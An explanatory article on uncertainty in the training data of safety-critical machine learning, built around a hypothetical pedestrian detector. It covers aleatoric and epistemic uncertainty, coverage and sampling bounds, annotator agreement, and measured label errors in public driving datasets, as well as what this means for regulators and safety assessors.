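# Uncertainty in training data for safety-critical machine learning, and how it is explained to engineers, regulators and safety assessors

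## What is uncertainty in training data, and how does it differ from a model's uncertainty?

Supervised learning is a way of building software from examples. A developer collects inputs, has people attach the right answer to each one, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs come close to those answers. For an image classifier, the inputs are photographs and the answers are labels such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The labelled examples used to adjust the model are the training data. Developers usually hold back other labelled examples as test data, to estimate how often the finished model errs on images it was not trained on.

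A component of this sort has no complete written specification. An engineer programming a conventional brake controller can write down what it must do at each speed and pedal position, and an inspector can check the program against that document. Nobody can write down, as rules about pixels, what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and light. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018), a white paper from the Fraunhofer software-engineering institute in Kaiserslautern, states that because an algorithm generalises the behaviour from a sample of data, developers can specify the behaviour they expect only in part and cannot assure it in all cases. The examples take the place of a specification. If they leave out some kind of pedestrian, the specification has a gap that reading the code will not reveal.

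Training-data uncertainty is doubt about whether a dataset is complete, correctly labelled and representative enough for its intended use. Model uncertainty is doubt about which of the models that fit a given dataset is right, and it does not include doubt about the dataset itself. For example, two networks may fit the same million images equally well and still give different outputs for the next one. Predictive uncertainty is the doubt a trained system assigns to one of its outputs, such as a probability of 0.7 that an image shows a pedestrian.

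### A pedestrian detector and the people who judge it

A hypothetical pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking passes camera frames to a neural network, which outputs a probability of "pedestrian" for each region of the frame. The car brakes when a region in its path scores above a threshold. The system's operational domain, meaning the conditions the developer intends it for, is city streets in dry and wet weather, by day, at dusk and under street lamps. The developer has trained the network on a million labelled frames, but hardly any or none of them may show a person in a wheelchair at dusk. The labels record only "pedestrian", so nobody can count the wheelchair users without going back through the frames.

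The developer's engineers decide whether to collect more frames, and which ones. They can write a data requirement, a checkable statement of what a dataset must contain or how accurate it must be, such as "at least 2,000 frames of wheelchair users in low light". A regulator decides whether the car may go on sale. A safety assessor, usually independent of the developer, judges the safety case (also called an assurance case), a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

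The detector's safety case will include a claim like "the detector finds pedestrians throughout its operational domain", with a test result as evidence. The assessor's confidence in that claim, meaning the degree of belief that it is true given the evidence, should depend on whether the test frames cover the domain. Neither the assessor nor the regulator collected the frames, so both rely on what the developer explains to them.

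### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually classify uncertainty by whether it can be reduced. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the observations, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and better evidence could reduce it.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) defines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty statistically. If some of the scenes that produce exactly the same input x contain a pedestrian and others do not, then the true answer Y cannot be predicted with certainty from x, even by someone who knows exactly how the two are related. The aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of Y given x, Var(Y | x). All remaining uncertainty is epistemic, whether it comes from too few examples or from a family of models that cannot express the true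 relationship.

Under this definition, the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what is measured. Gruber and colleagues use a die as their example. With no information about the throw, the result of a fair die is pure chance. If the starting position and every rotation were known, physics would determine the result, and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain. The same applies to the detector. At dusk, a dim upright smudge may be a person or a post, and more frames from the same camera will not show which. An infrared sensor might, but the developer would then have a new kind of input and very few examples of it. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes this trade-off. A second measured feature can separate two overlapping classes, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but it also spreads the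 same examples over a larger space with more empty regions, which raises epistemic uncertainty.

Many authors attribute aleatoric uncertainty to the data and epistemic uncertainty to the model. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes this as the traditional distinction. Fakour and colleagues instead treat aleatoric and epistemic as categories of uncertainty, and data and model as sources that can each contribute to either category. They count missing values as an epistemic data problem, since more information would fix it, and measurement noise as a mostly aleatoric one. They also note that other writers treat thin coverage of some cases as model uncertainty.

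The detector's dataset has both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Some of its dusk frames are so dark that careful annotators disagree about them, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because annotators will also disagree about new frames of the same kind. The dataset may also lack wheelchair users at dusk, and this uncertainty is epistemic because developers could reduce it by photographing them. A developer who equates "data uncertainty" with irreducible noise will have no term for this gap, and may conclude that nothing more can be done about the data. Training-data uncertainty therefore needs its own definition, which refers to the dataset and its intended use and leaves open whether the uncertainty is reducible.

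### Two accounts of where the doubt comes from

In 2018, Kläs and Vollmer proposed a classification for practitioners, based on what an engineer can measure and manage. It has three layers. The innermost is model fit, the error that remains because the learned model is imperfect, which a developer estimates with ordinary accuracy measures on test data. The next is data quality, the additional uncertainty that arises when the model receives inputs in poor conditions, such as low light, low resolution or a camera out of focus. The outermost is scope compliance, which Kläs defines as the likelihood that the model is currently operating on cases within its intended application scope.

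Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians on clear frames and 6% on frames from a dirty lens. Model fit accounts for the first figure and data quality for the extra four percentage points. If an owner drives the car on an unlit mountain road, the problem is scope compliance, and neither figure applies. A car can also end up out of scope without going anywhere new, because its surroundings change. Kläs mentions that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, so a sign recogniser tested on 2016 data was soon partly out of date.

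"Data quality" in this scheme means the quality of the inputs the model receives in use, not the quality of the training set. How the scheme classifies the missing wheelchair users depends on the definition of scope. If the scope is whatever the developer trained and tested for, a wheelchair user at dusk is a scope violation. If it is what the developer intends, namely all pedestrians on city streets, the wheelchair user is within scope, and the model-fit figure is wrong because the test frames came from the same incomplete collection. Kläs states that his statistical guarantees require a test dataset that represents the intended scope, and that selection bias in the sample invalidates them. The classification is useful for organising measurements if the test data can be trusted, but doubt about the data undermines the measurements in every layer.

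Gruber and colleagues use the term "data uncertainty" for uncertainty about how a dataset relates to the real world, including anything unknown about how it was created. This is close to training-data uncertainty but broader, because it isn't tied to one intended use. They borrow from survey research, where statisticians have long traced errors through each stage of collecting and processing answers, and they argue that machine-learning researchers have concentrated on quantifying uncertainty and largely neglected its sources.

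Gruber and colleagues also argue that one can ignore the possibility of having the wrong kind of model only if the data contain every relevant feature, free of measurement error. They are responding to authors who hold that, because deep neural networks can approximate almost any function, one need only worry about the number of examples.

Label errors show why. Let Z be the truth (1 for a pedestrian) and Y the label an annotator wrote. For any input x, Gruber and colleagues derive

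$$P(Y=1\mid x) = P(Z=1\mid x) + P(Y=1, Z=0\mid x) - P(Y=0, Z=1\mid x).$$

A model that learns the labels perfectly outputs the true probability of a pedestrian, plus the rate of false "pedestrian" labels, minus the rate of missed pedestrians. In a made-up example, 90% of the low, seated shapes in a certain kind of dusk frame are people. Annotators wrongly label 2% of all such shapes "pedestrian" and 30% "no pedestrian". The perfect learner outputs 0.90 + 0.02 − 0.30 = 0.62. More frames from the same annotators would only bring a model's estimate closer to 0.62. Gruber and colleagues class this bias as a form of model uncertainty that a larger sample cannot reduce, but it comes entirely from the labels. An assessor who hears "model uncertainty" might reasonably ask for a better model, which would not help.

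### Splitting the uncertainty of a prediction

The usual way to put numbers on the aleatoric and epistemic parts of a prediction uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability is. For a yes/no question with probability p of "yes", the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5.

The developer trains several networks on the same data, with different random starting values, and gives them all the same image. Such a group is an ensemble. One then computes the entropy of the networks' average probability (the total) and the average of the networks' separate entropies. The gap between the two is the ensemble's disagreement:

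total entropy = average entropy of the models + their disagreement.

Researchers commonly interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Here is the calculation for five networks and three images.

| Probability of "pedestrian" from the five models | Total (bits) | Average (bits) | Disagreement (bits) | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | The image is ambiguous |
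| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.89 | The models lack knowledge |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | Hardly any uncertainty |

If the image in the last row shows a wheelchair user at dusk, all five models are wrong to give a pedestrian probability of 0.01, yet both parts of the uncertainty are close to zero. This can happen because the five networks learned from the same frames. If every low, wheeled shape at dusk in those frames was a shopping trolley or a parked bicycle, the data support the answer "no pedestrian", and all five networks learn it.

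Entropy is the penalty a forecaster expects if the forecast has the odds right, where the penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happens. The five models' expected penalty is 0.08 bits, but with a person in the road the actual penalty is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, some eighty times as much. The entropy split does not reflect this gap because it is calculated from the models' beliefs alone. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes the general point that an action can be optimal under a model's beliefs while those beliefs match reality badly.

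The output format contributes too, because a classifier's probabilities must sum to 1 over the classes it has. Fakour and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a cactus and returns something like 0.15 and 0.85, since it has no output for "neither". The detector likewise has no third output for inputs unlike anything in its training frames.

The row with five identical wrong answers is a constructed worst case. Real networks sometimes disagree on unfamiliar images, and experiments on uncertainty estimators have to measure how reliably they do so. But disagreement can be zero even when the data have a serious gap, so a safety assessor cannot take a zero in the disagreement column as evidence that the data are complete.

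### The dispute over the division

Since 2024 several researchers have argued that the aleatoric/epistemic division is confused. Bickford Smith and colleagues find that the literature uses "aleatoric" for at least four quantities, including the randomness in the process that generated the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, and the average entropy in the split above. People also use "epistemic" for two things, the models' disagreement and the amount by which uncertainty would fall after unlimited new data. The disagreement is only an estimate of that fall, and sometimes a very poor one. In the wheelchair case the estimate is zero, although a few thousand well-chosen frames could move all five models' predictions away from 0.01.

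Their alternative starts from a decision and defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose the loss from missing a pedestrian is 50 times the loss from braking unnecessarily. If the probability of a pedestrian is 0.01, the expected loss is 0.5 for driving on and 0.99 for braking, so the car drives on. If missing a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad, the expected loss of driving on rises to 10 and the car brakes. This definition makes it clear that an engineer and a regulator who weigh the harms differently need different measures of uncertainty. However, the calculation still depends on the probability of 0.01, which came from the incomplete frames.

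*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci for the ICLR machine-learning conference, also argues that popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty directly contradict each other. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, cites work that questions whether anyone can separate the two cleanly in very large models, where missing knowledge and random variation interact.

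Some papers defend a modest version of the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the terms are unambiguous inside a chosen model of the situation and lose their meaning outside it. For example, the uncertainty in a coin toss is aleatoric until someone models the physics of the coin. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds together, keeps the distinction but accepts that measuring more features can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty. That is close to what Gruber and colleagues concluded from the die. Defenders and critics of the division therefore agree that calling an uncertainty reducible means little until one has stated which inputs and further data are meant.

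Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example much like the missing wheelchair users. All training data come from one region of input, region 0, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, region 1, the label equals a hidden bit about which the training data contain no information. A prediction in region 1 therefore has one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic by the standard measure, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would have none. More examples from region 0 never reduce this uncertainty, but a single example from region 1 removes it. Young concludes that epistemic uncertainty has two parts, one that shrinks with more of the same data and one that shrinks only with data from somewhere else.

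Young also shows that when the usual collection process occasionally reaches region 1, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to how often it does. For the detector, if one random frame in two million shows a wheelchair user at dusk, there is about a 61% chance that another million random frames will contain none. Filming wheelchair users for one evening would help more.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof covers a case designed so that one region carries no information about the other. With real images, a network trained on frames of wheelchair users at noon and of people walking at dusk probably learns something about wheelchair users at dusk, but it is hard to know how much without frames of wheelchair users at dusk to test it on.

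## Where does the uncertainty in a dataset come from, and how is it measured?

To collect the missing frames, a developer must notice that they are missing. This requires a list of what the dataset should contain and a count of what it contains, and either can be wrong.

### Listing the conditions

The list starts from the operational domain, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines as a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution of values, taking account of correlations between the parameters. The definition is in EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the 2024 report of a research project on approving machine learning in aircraft. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis wrote the report for EASA, and the opinions in it are their own.

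EASA defines an edge case as a rare value of one parameter and a corner case as a rare combination of values of at least two. For the pedestrian detector, a wheelchair user is an edge case and a wheelchair user at dusk is a corner case. Both terms apply here only if the developer has a parameter for how the pedestrian moves. Without one, the wheelchair user is what EASA calls a novelty, meaning data that appear to lie inside the domain only because the domain lacks the parameter that would distinguish them. The report reproduces a classification of unusual road scenes that lists a rollator, a wheeled walking frame, as an example of an unknown object, along with lost objects, a bear and a tiger.

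Suppose the developer settles on five parameters: three kinds of light, two of weather, three distances, three degrees of occlusion (how much of the person something else hides), and five kinds of pedestrian (adults on foot, children, wheelchair users, rollator users and people pushing prams). These give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 270 combinations. Adding two parameters with four values each would raise the total to 4,320. Software testers use combinatorial testing to deal with this growth. Its simplest form requires only that every pair of values from different parameters occur together at least once. The five parameters have 100 such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen scenes can contain all of them. A developer can then report coverage as the share of pairs that occur in the dataset.

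A dataset that lacks only wheelchair users at dusk has a pair coverage of 99%. One that lacks only distant prams in the rain has a pair coverage of 100%, because each pair appears in other frames, which show distant prams in dry weather, nearby prams in the rain and other distant pedestrians in the rain. The score gives all pairs equal weight, counts a pair as covered after a single frame, and ignores combinations of three. It also includes only the parameters the developer thought of.

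### Borrowing the list from elsewhere

Developers can depend less on their own imagination by taking the list from a source that many people have compiled. Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) tried this for a detector of emergency road vehicles in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*. An ontology is a structured vocabulary of the things in a domain and the relations between them, for example that a conventional fire engine is a kind of fire truck and has a ladder. They took the basic structure of theirs from KBpedia, a public resource that merges seven knowledge bases. They filled in the detail from Wikipedia, because KBpedia had "ambulance" but no entry for rarer types such as ambulances that carry organs for transplant. The result has six categories, from medical vehicles to tow trucks. They found no ontology of image quality, so they assembled one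 from academic papers, with entries for blur, contrast, illumination, occlusion and resolution at several levels of severity.

They then compiled three datasets of 504 images each: a full one, one without tow trucks and one without fog. People labelled every image with its vehicles and image faults, software turned the labels into a searchable database, and simple queries counted the images for each entry. A count of zero marks a gap. The full dataset was meant to have 84 images of each vehicle category, but the counts showed 103 with medical vehicles, 93 with fire vehicles and 92 with police vehicles, because some photographs contained more than one kind.

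The researchers created the gaps in this experiment by removing entries already on their list. The experiment therefore shows that counting against a list finds such gaps, but does not show whether the list was complete. Checking only that each entry is present is also lenient, since the full dataset passed with strong defocus blur in only six of its 504 images. The researchers assumed equal shares of each vehicle type because they could not find out how common each type is on real roads, which varies between cities and states.

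Applying the method to the pedestrian detector would require labelling a million frames for posture, mobility aids, light and weather. Labelling is the expensive part, so developers will be tempted to inspect only a sample.

### What a sample with no wheelchair users proves

Suppose the developer draws 3,000 scenes at random, has people look through them, and finds no wheelchair user. If the true share of scenes with a wheelchair user is p, the chance that n independent scenes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

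$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a random sample of size n contains no wheelchair users, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on their frequency at about 3/n. For n = 3,000, that is 1 in 1,000. If wheelchair users were more common than that, a random sample of this size would miss them all less than one time in twenty.

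A share just under the bound of 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost a thousand encounters with wheelchair users every day for a fleet of 10,000 cars that each pass 100 scenes a day. To get a bound of 1 in 2 million, the example used earlier, people would have to look through 6 million scenes and find no wheelchair users.

The bound also holds only if the scenes are independent and sampled at random from the traffic the car will meet. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames cover 100 seconds of driving. If the 3,000 frames come from 30 drives, and frames within a drive are nearly identical, the sample is closer to 30 observations than to 3,000, and the bound rises to about 1 in 10. If the test drivers worked from nine to five in summer, the bound describes daytime summer traffic, and a larger sample from those hours would not make it apply to dusk. If reviewers notice only 80% of the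 wheelchair users in the frames, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800.

The calculation gives an upper limit on a frequency. Converting that limit into a degree of belief about the dataset requires further assumptions.

### Representative or balanced

A dataset is representative if conditions occur in it about as often as they will in use. It is balanced if each condition that affects performance makes up a similar share of the data. These aims conflict for rare and dangerous cases. By the earlier calculation, a representative set of a million frames will probably contain no wheelchair user at dusk. A developer who deliberately films two thousand such frames makes the training set more useful but less representative.

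The report for EASA describes this conflict and reports finding no published method for balancing all the influencing factors while keeping the data representative. It concludes that the developer can only reach a trade-off, guided by expert analysis. For test data, the developer can partly avoid the conflict by oversampling the rare condition, reporting the miss rate for each condition separately, and weighting the rates by how often each condition occurs. The weights then have to come from another source, such as a traffic survey.

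Formulas for balance can mislead. The report quotes one from a draft of an international standard on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259-2. For a feature such as brightness, with A the value for one image and B the average over the dataset, balance is

$$X = \left(\max \frac{|A-B|}{B}\right)^{-1}.$$

A set of frames filmed only at noon might have an average brightness of 120, with no frame below 100 or above 140. The largest deviation is 20/120, so X = 6. Adding enough dusk frames with a brightness of 30 to bring the average down to 110 raises the largest deviation to 80/110, and X drops to about 1.4. The score gets worse even though the new frames fill a gap, and a single nearly black frame would have much the same effect. The draft's measures of diversity have a different weakness. Label richness, for example, is the number of different labels in the dataset, which for the pedestrian detector is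 2 whether or not the dataset includes wheelchair users.

In *MLEAP Final Report*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of a dataset. The consortium reviewed more than 80 references and tested the methods it judged applicable, first on small datasets and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air-traffic instructions, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. No tested method isolated even a subset of the factors, mainly because few had been designed to measure completeness or representativeness. The methods gave some results on tables and images, but their results on speech were not helpful. Galibert and colleagues call the information the methods provide "fuzzy" and write that it requires rigorous expert analysis, though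 they remain fairly positive about using the methods to structure an assessment. A coverage percentage in a safety case therefore depends partly on someone's judgement, and it makes sense for an assessor to ask who made it.

### Agreement between annotators

Counting conditions presupposes that the labels are right. The usual check is to give the same images to two annotators and see how often they agree, but raw agreement flatters the labels if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if each annotator answered at random with their usual frequencies,

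$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 image regions, and each labels 900 "pedestrian" and 100 "no pedestrian". They agree on 900 regions, so p_o = 0.90. Chance would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Both choose "pedestrian" for 850 regions and "no pedestrian" for 50, and they disagree on the other 100. Kappa is low because they agree on only a third of the 150 regions that at least one of them labels "no pedestrian". If each annotator used the two labels equally often, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

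Kappa therefore depends on both the class shares and the quality of the annotation, which makes it hard to use for comparing datasets with different shares. It also does not detect errors that annotators share. If both have learned to skip anything on wheels, they will agree perfectly about wheelchair users even though both miss them.

A low kappa does not identify why annotators disagree. One of them may have been careless, in which case a third opinion will help, or the image may be ambiguous, in which case further opinions will also be divided.

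### Ambiguous pedestrians

Scholz (2024), in *Garbage in, Garbage out*, a bachelor thesis done at the data-quality company Quality Match, tried to measure the second kind of disagreement in EuroCity Persons, a set of street images from 31 European cities. For 6,000 images, annotators answered questions such as "Is the object in the box a human being?" with yes, no or "can't solve". Five people answered first, and up to five more joined if the first five disagreed. The ambiguity score is

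$$b = 1 - \left(1-\frac{n_{cs}}{n}\right)\cdot 2\left|p_{yes}-0.5\right|,$$

where n is the number of answers, n_cs the number of "can't solve" answers, and p_yes the share of "yes" among the rest. Six yes, two no and two "can't solve" give p_yes = 0.75 and b = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A unanimous answer gives 0, and an even split gives 1.

By this measure, about 8.6% of the training instances and 7.3% of the validation instances were ambiguous. These percentages are partly predictions, because people voted only on the 6,000-image subset and a model trained on their votes simulated the votes for the rest. Removing the ambiguous instances improved the detector's log-average miss rate, the standard score in pedestrian detection, mostly by reducing false alarms. But Scholz found that ambiguity was correlated with occlusion, and he describes a trade-off between clean data and representative data.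 This trade-off is difficult for an emergency brake, because a person stepping out from behind a parked van is hard to label and is also someone the brake is meant to protect.

A developer can keep doubtful cases and store the annotators' votes as soft labels. A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer, such as 0.73 "pedestrian" if 8 of 11 did. With so few votes, the share is only a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for 8 out of 11 is about 0.43 to 0.90, and even a unanimous 11 out of 11 is compatible with a true share as low as 0.74. The votes can also depend on how the question is put. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four datasets and compared annotators who saw a suggested class with annotators who did not. On kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the share of votes for the suggested class by 16.8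 percentage points, which a statistical correction reduced to 7.2. On KITTI, a set of German street scenes, they found little or no such effect.

### Plain errors

Some labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller documented this in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), and Scholz lists the image sets CIFAR, MNIST and ImageNet and the text set IMDB among those with known label errors. Every example in a classification dataset like these has a label, but in object detection datasets, labels can also be missing. If nobody draws a box around a person in an image, a network trained on that image learns to treat the person as background.

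Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured how often KITTI's labels miss or misplace pedestrians. Annotators searched 1,497 images for every human figure, drew boxes, and then answered questions about each box, with 48 answers per box on average. The original dataset had 896 pedestrian labels in these images. It had no box for 228 reasonably visible pedestrians and a badly placed box for another 156. These counts include only people who were at least 25 pixels tall, mostly outside the regions that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabelled, and accepted by at least half the annotators who voted on them.

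The reported error rate is between 18% and 49%, depending on what counts as an error. The rate is the number of missing and misplaced labels divided by that number plus the 896 original labels. The 49% includes tiny, doubtful human figures and the deliberately unlabelled regions. Stricter criteria give a rate below the reported "at least 18%". If one counts only people at least 40 pixels tall with 80% of the votes, and leaves out the unlabelled regions, the paper's counts give 129 errors, or about 13% by the same formula. Three of the six authors worked at Quality Match, which has a commercial interest in label errors being common. The counts are detailed enough for a reader to choose a threshold and recalculate the rate.

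The 2026 study, which shares four authors with the 2025 study, extended the method to all object classes in KITTI and to three other widely used datasets. The percentages in the table are relative to the number of original labels. "Clear" objects have at least 80% of the votes.

| Dataset | Labelled objects, before → after | Missing labels, all objects | Missing labels, clear objects at least 40 pixels tall |
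|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 62,649 → 65,856 | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 → 34,262 | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 36,781 → 51,487 | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| KITTI | 39,597 → 63,348 | 57.4% | 2.4% |

The 60% rise in KITTI needs careful interpretation because much of it consists of small objects and objects in regions that KITTI's makers chose not to label. Among clear, reasonably large objects, the share of missing labels is 2.4%. This smaller figure is more relevant to a brake that must react to people nearby, although a distant pedestrian may be nearby a few seconds later. In all four datasets, missing boxes far outnumber wrong classes, at least when all objects are counted.

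Relabelled data still contains errors. When experts checked samples of the new labels, they found that the new KITTI labels missed 11.6% of visible objects, compared with 41.5% for the old ones. Each expert reviewed a different subset of the images, so these rates don't show how much the experts would have disagreed. Cheap relabelling can make the data worse. In the 2025 study, the low-quality strategies introduced more errors than they removed, and asking 11 people the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?" introduced several hundred errors, judged against the more expensive labels.

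Wrong test labels also distort the measured quality of a detector. Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on the old and the new labels by average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. On COCO the best detector, Grounding DINO, fell from 56.9 to 52.1. On KITTI a detector called YOLOv8-L, trained on the old labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7, while Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Part of the fall on KITTI must come from the newly labelled regions, which changed the task as well as the labels. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, which fits COCO better than KITTI. Scholz also saw places change on the EuroCity Persons leaderboard after he corrected errors. For a safety case, the ranking is less important than the miss rate, which depends on which objects the test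 labels include.

### Searching for errors automatically

Since checking every image is expensive, several tools compare a trained detector's output with the labels and flag discrepancies for people to review. Researchers have mostly tested these tools on errors they inserted themselves. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) presents a tool that learns from simulated errors, which it says probably do not cover every kind of real error.

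The 2026 relabelling made it possible to test such tools on real errors. The simplest method worked best. It takes every box that the detector proposes but the labels lack, and sorts these boxes by the detector's confidence. On Cityscapes, at the best threshold, it found 44% of the real errors, and 28% of the boxes it flagged were real errors. On KITTI the figures were 62% and 57%. Three purpose-made tools did worse on all four datasets. In the 2025 study, the automatic search failed to find up to 66% of the missing pedestrian labels, mainly because the detectors proposed no box for those pedestrians.

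A detector that has never learned to recognise wheelchair users will tend not to propose boxes around them. If annotators overlooked wheelchair users, a label check that uses this detector is therefore unlikely to find the missing labels. An assessor who reads "automatic label check: no errors found" should ask what data the checking model was trained on.

### Labels that follow the wrong rule

Labels can also be consistent and correct by their own rules but unsuited to the use. KITTI has separate classes for pedestrians and sitting persons. In the 2025 recheck of KITTI, a box's pedestrian score depended on the extent to which annotators judged it to show a real human who was standing, walking or running. "Sitting or lying down" and "riding or driving a vehicle" were separate answers. Annotators would presumably choose one of these for a wheelchair user, who would then score close to zero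 as a pedestrian. EuroCity Persons marks people who are sitting or lying down as regions to ignore, so finding them neither raises nor lowers a detector's score.

These are reasonable rules for a research benchmark. A developer who trains an emergency brake on such data inherits them, and none of the measures described so far would reveal a problem, because the annotators agree, the error rate is low, and the search tool finds nothing. The developer would discover the problem only by comparing the labelling instructions with the intended use.

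### Sensors, unknown origins and ageing

Cameras add noise of their own. An engineer can measure it by photographing an unchanging scene many times and computing the standard deviation of each pixel's value. Suppose the deviation at dusk is 5 brightness units, and a dark wheel differs from the road behind it by 4. A single frame will often fail to separate the two. Averaging 25 frames would cut the noise to 1 unit, but this doesn't work from a moving car because the scene changes between frames, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for that camera. The standard deviation describes the sensor's noise but doesn't show whether that noise changes the detector's output, which is what an engineer would most like to know.

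The remedy is to include degraded images in the training data. Vonderhaar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained only on clear images did well only on clear images, while one trained on a mixture handled clear, noisy and blurred images. They made most of their own degraded images by editing good photographs, so they knew the exact severity of each fault. Counting foggy images does not show whether fog added by software teaches a network about real fog.

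Provenance is the record of where each item came from: the place, the time, the camera and the instructions the annotator followed. Vonderhaar and colleagues found their photographs through Google Images, which is adequate for a demonstration but would leave most of this record unknown in a safety case. A simple measure is the share of items with a complete record, and the effect of missing records on other measures can be calculated. Suppose 70% of the detector's frames have a time stamp, and 4% of those were taken at dusk. The share of dusk frames in the whole set is then between 2.8% and 32.8%, depending on how many of the frames without a time stamp were taken at dusk. If those frames resemble the others, the share is 4%, but time stamps rarely go missing at random. The frames without them might all come from one older camera that never recorded the time. Missing provenance also undermines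 the rule of three, because nobody can tell which frames come from the same drive.

Data also become outdated. A developer can compare two periods with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's shares in the two periods. If people on foot went from 92% to 85% of road users in the frames, cyclists stayed at 7% and e-scooter riders went from 1% to 8%, the distance is ½(7 + 0 + 7) = 7 percentage points. It would be zero if the labels recorded only "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" and their shares stayed the same. A developer therefore can't use the distance to detect new kinds of road user until someone adds a category for them or, in EASA's terms, until a novelty has become a parameter.

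### When more data cannot help

All these measures assume that better labelling or wider collection would reveal the truth. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, set out a case where more observations of the same kind cannot. Let o stand for everything that the dataset records and z for a quantity that it does not record. Any account of how they are related has the form

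$$p_q(o,z) = p(o)\,q(z\mid o),$$

where p(o) is the distribution of the records and q is an assumption about the hidden quantity given the records. Adding up over all values of z gives back p(o), whatever q is. Every q therefore fits the records equally well, and even perfect knowledge of p(o), which is what unlimited data would provide, cannot select the right one.

Arrest records reflect offending, but also where the police patrol and what they write down. Similarly, the number of recorded disease cases is the number of infections multiplied by the share that doctors detect, so 1,000 recorded cases may mean 2,000 infections with half detected, or 10,000 with a tenth detected. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a new kind of observation, such as testing a random sample of the population, rather than another year of case counts.

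The same argument applies to road data. Suppose 5% of dusk frames have a "pedestrian" label. Pedestrians may appear in 5% of the frames and the annotators find them all, or they may appear in 10% and the annotators miss half. Labelling another million such frames in the same way would give about 5% in either case. A thermal camera on some of the cars, or an observer on the pavement recording pedestrians, could distinguish the two cases.

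The problem is worse when the label is a proxy for something else. A developer might save money by labelling a frame "hazard" whenever the human driver braked, but that label records only what the driver noticed. If drivers tend to overlook wheelchair users at dusk, the frames in which they do so will be labelled "no hazard", and a network that reproduces the labels perfectly will overlook the same people. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish this fault from two others, inaccurate records and accurate records that cover only part of the population. Their example of partial coverage is an employer who has performance ratings only for the people it hired. A car that uploads frames only when its detector fires would have the same fault, because the pedestrians it misses never reach the dataset. Making the labels more accurate fixes inaccurate records but not the other two faults.

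The limit applies to a particular target under particular assumptions. Mukundan and colleagues give the detection of diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina as an example where labels do support the claim, because the disease has visible signs there and ophthalmologists supplied the reference labels. Labels for whether a person is in a given region of the frame mostly support the claim too, and few people would dispute them in well-lit frames. They stop supporting it at dusk, under heavy occlusion, or when they are taken from driver behaviour.

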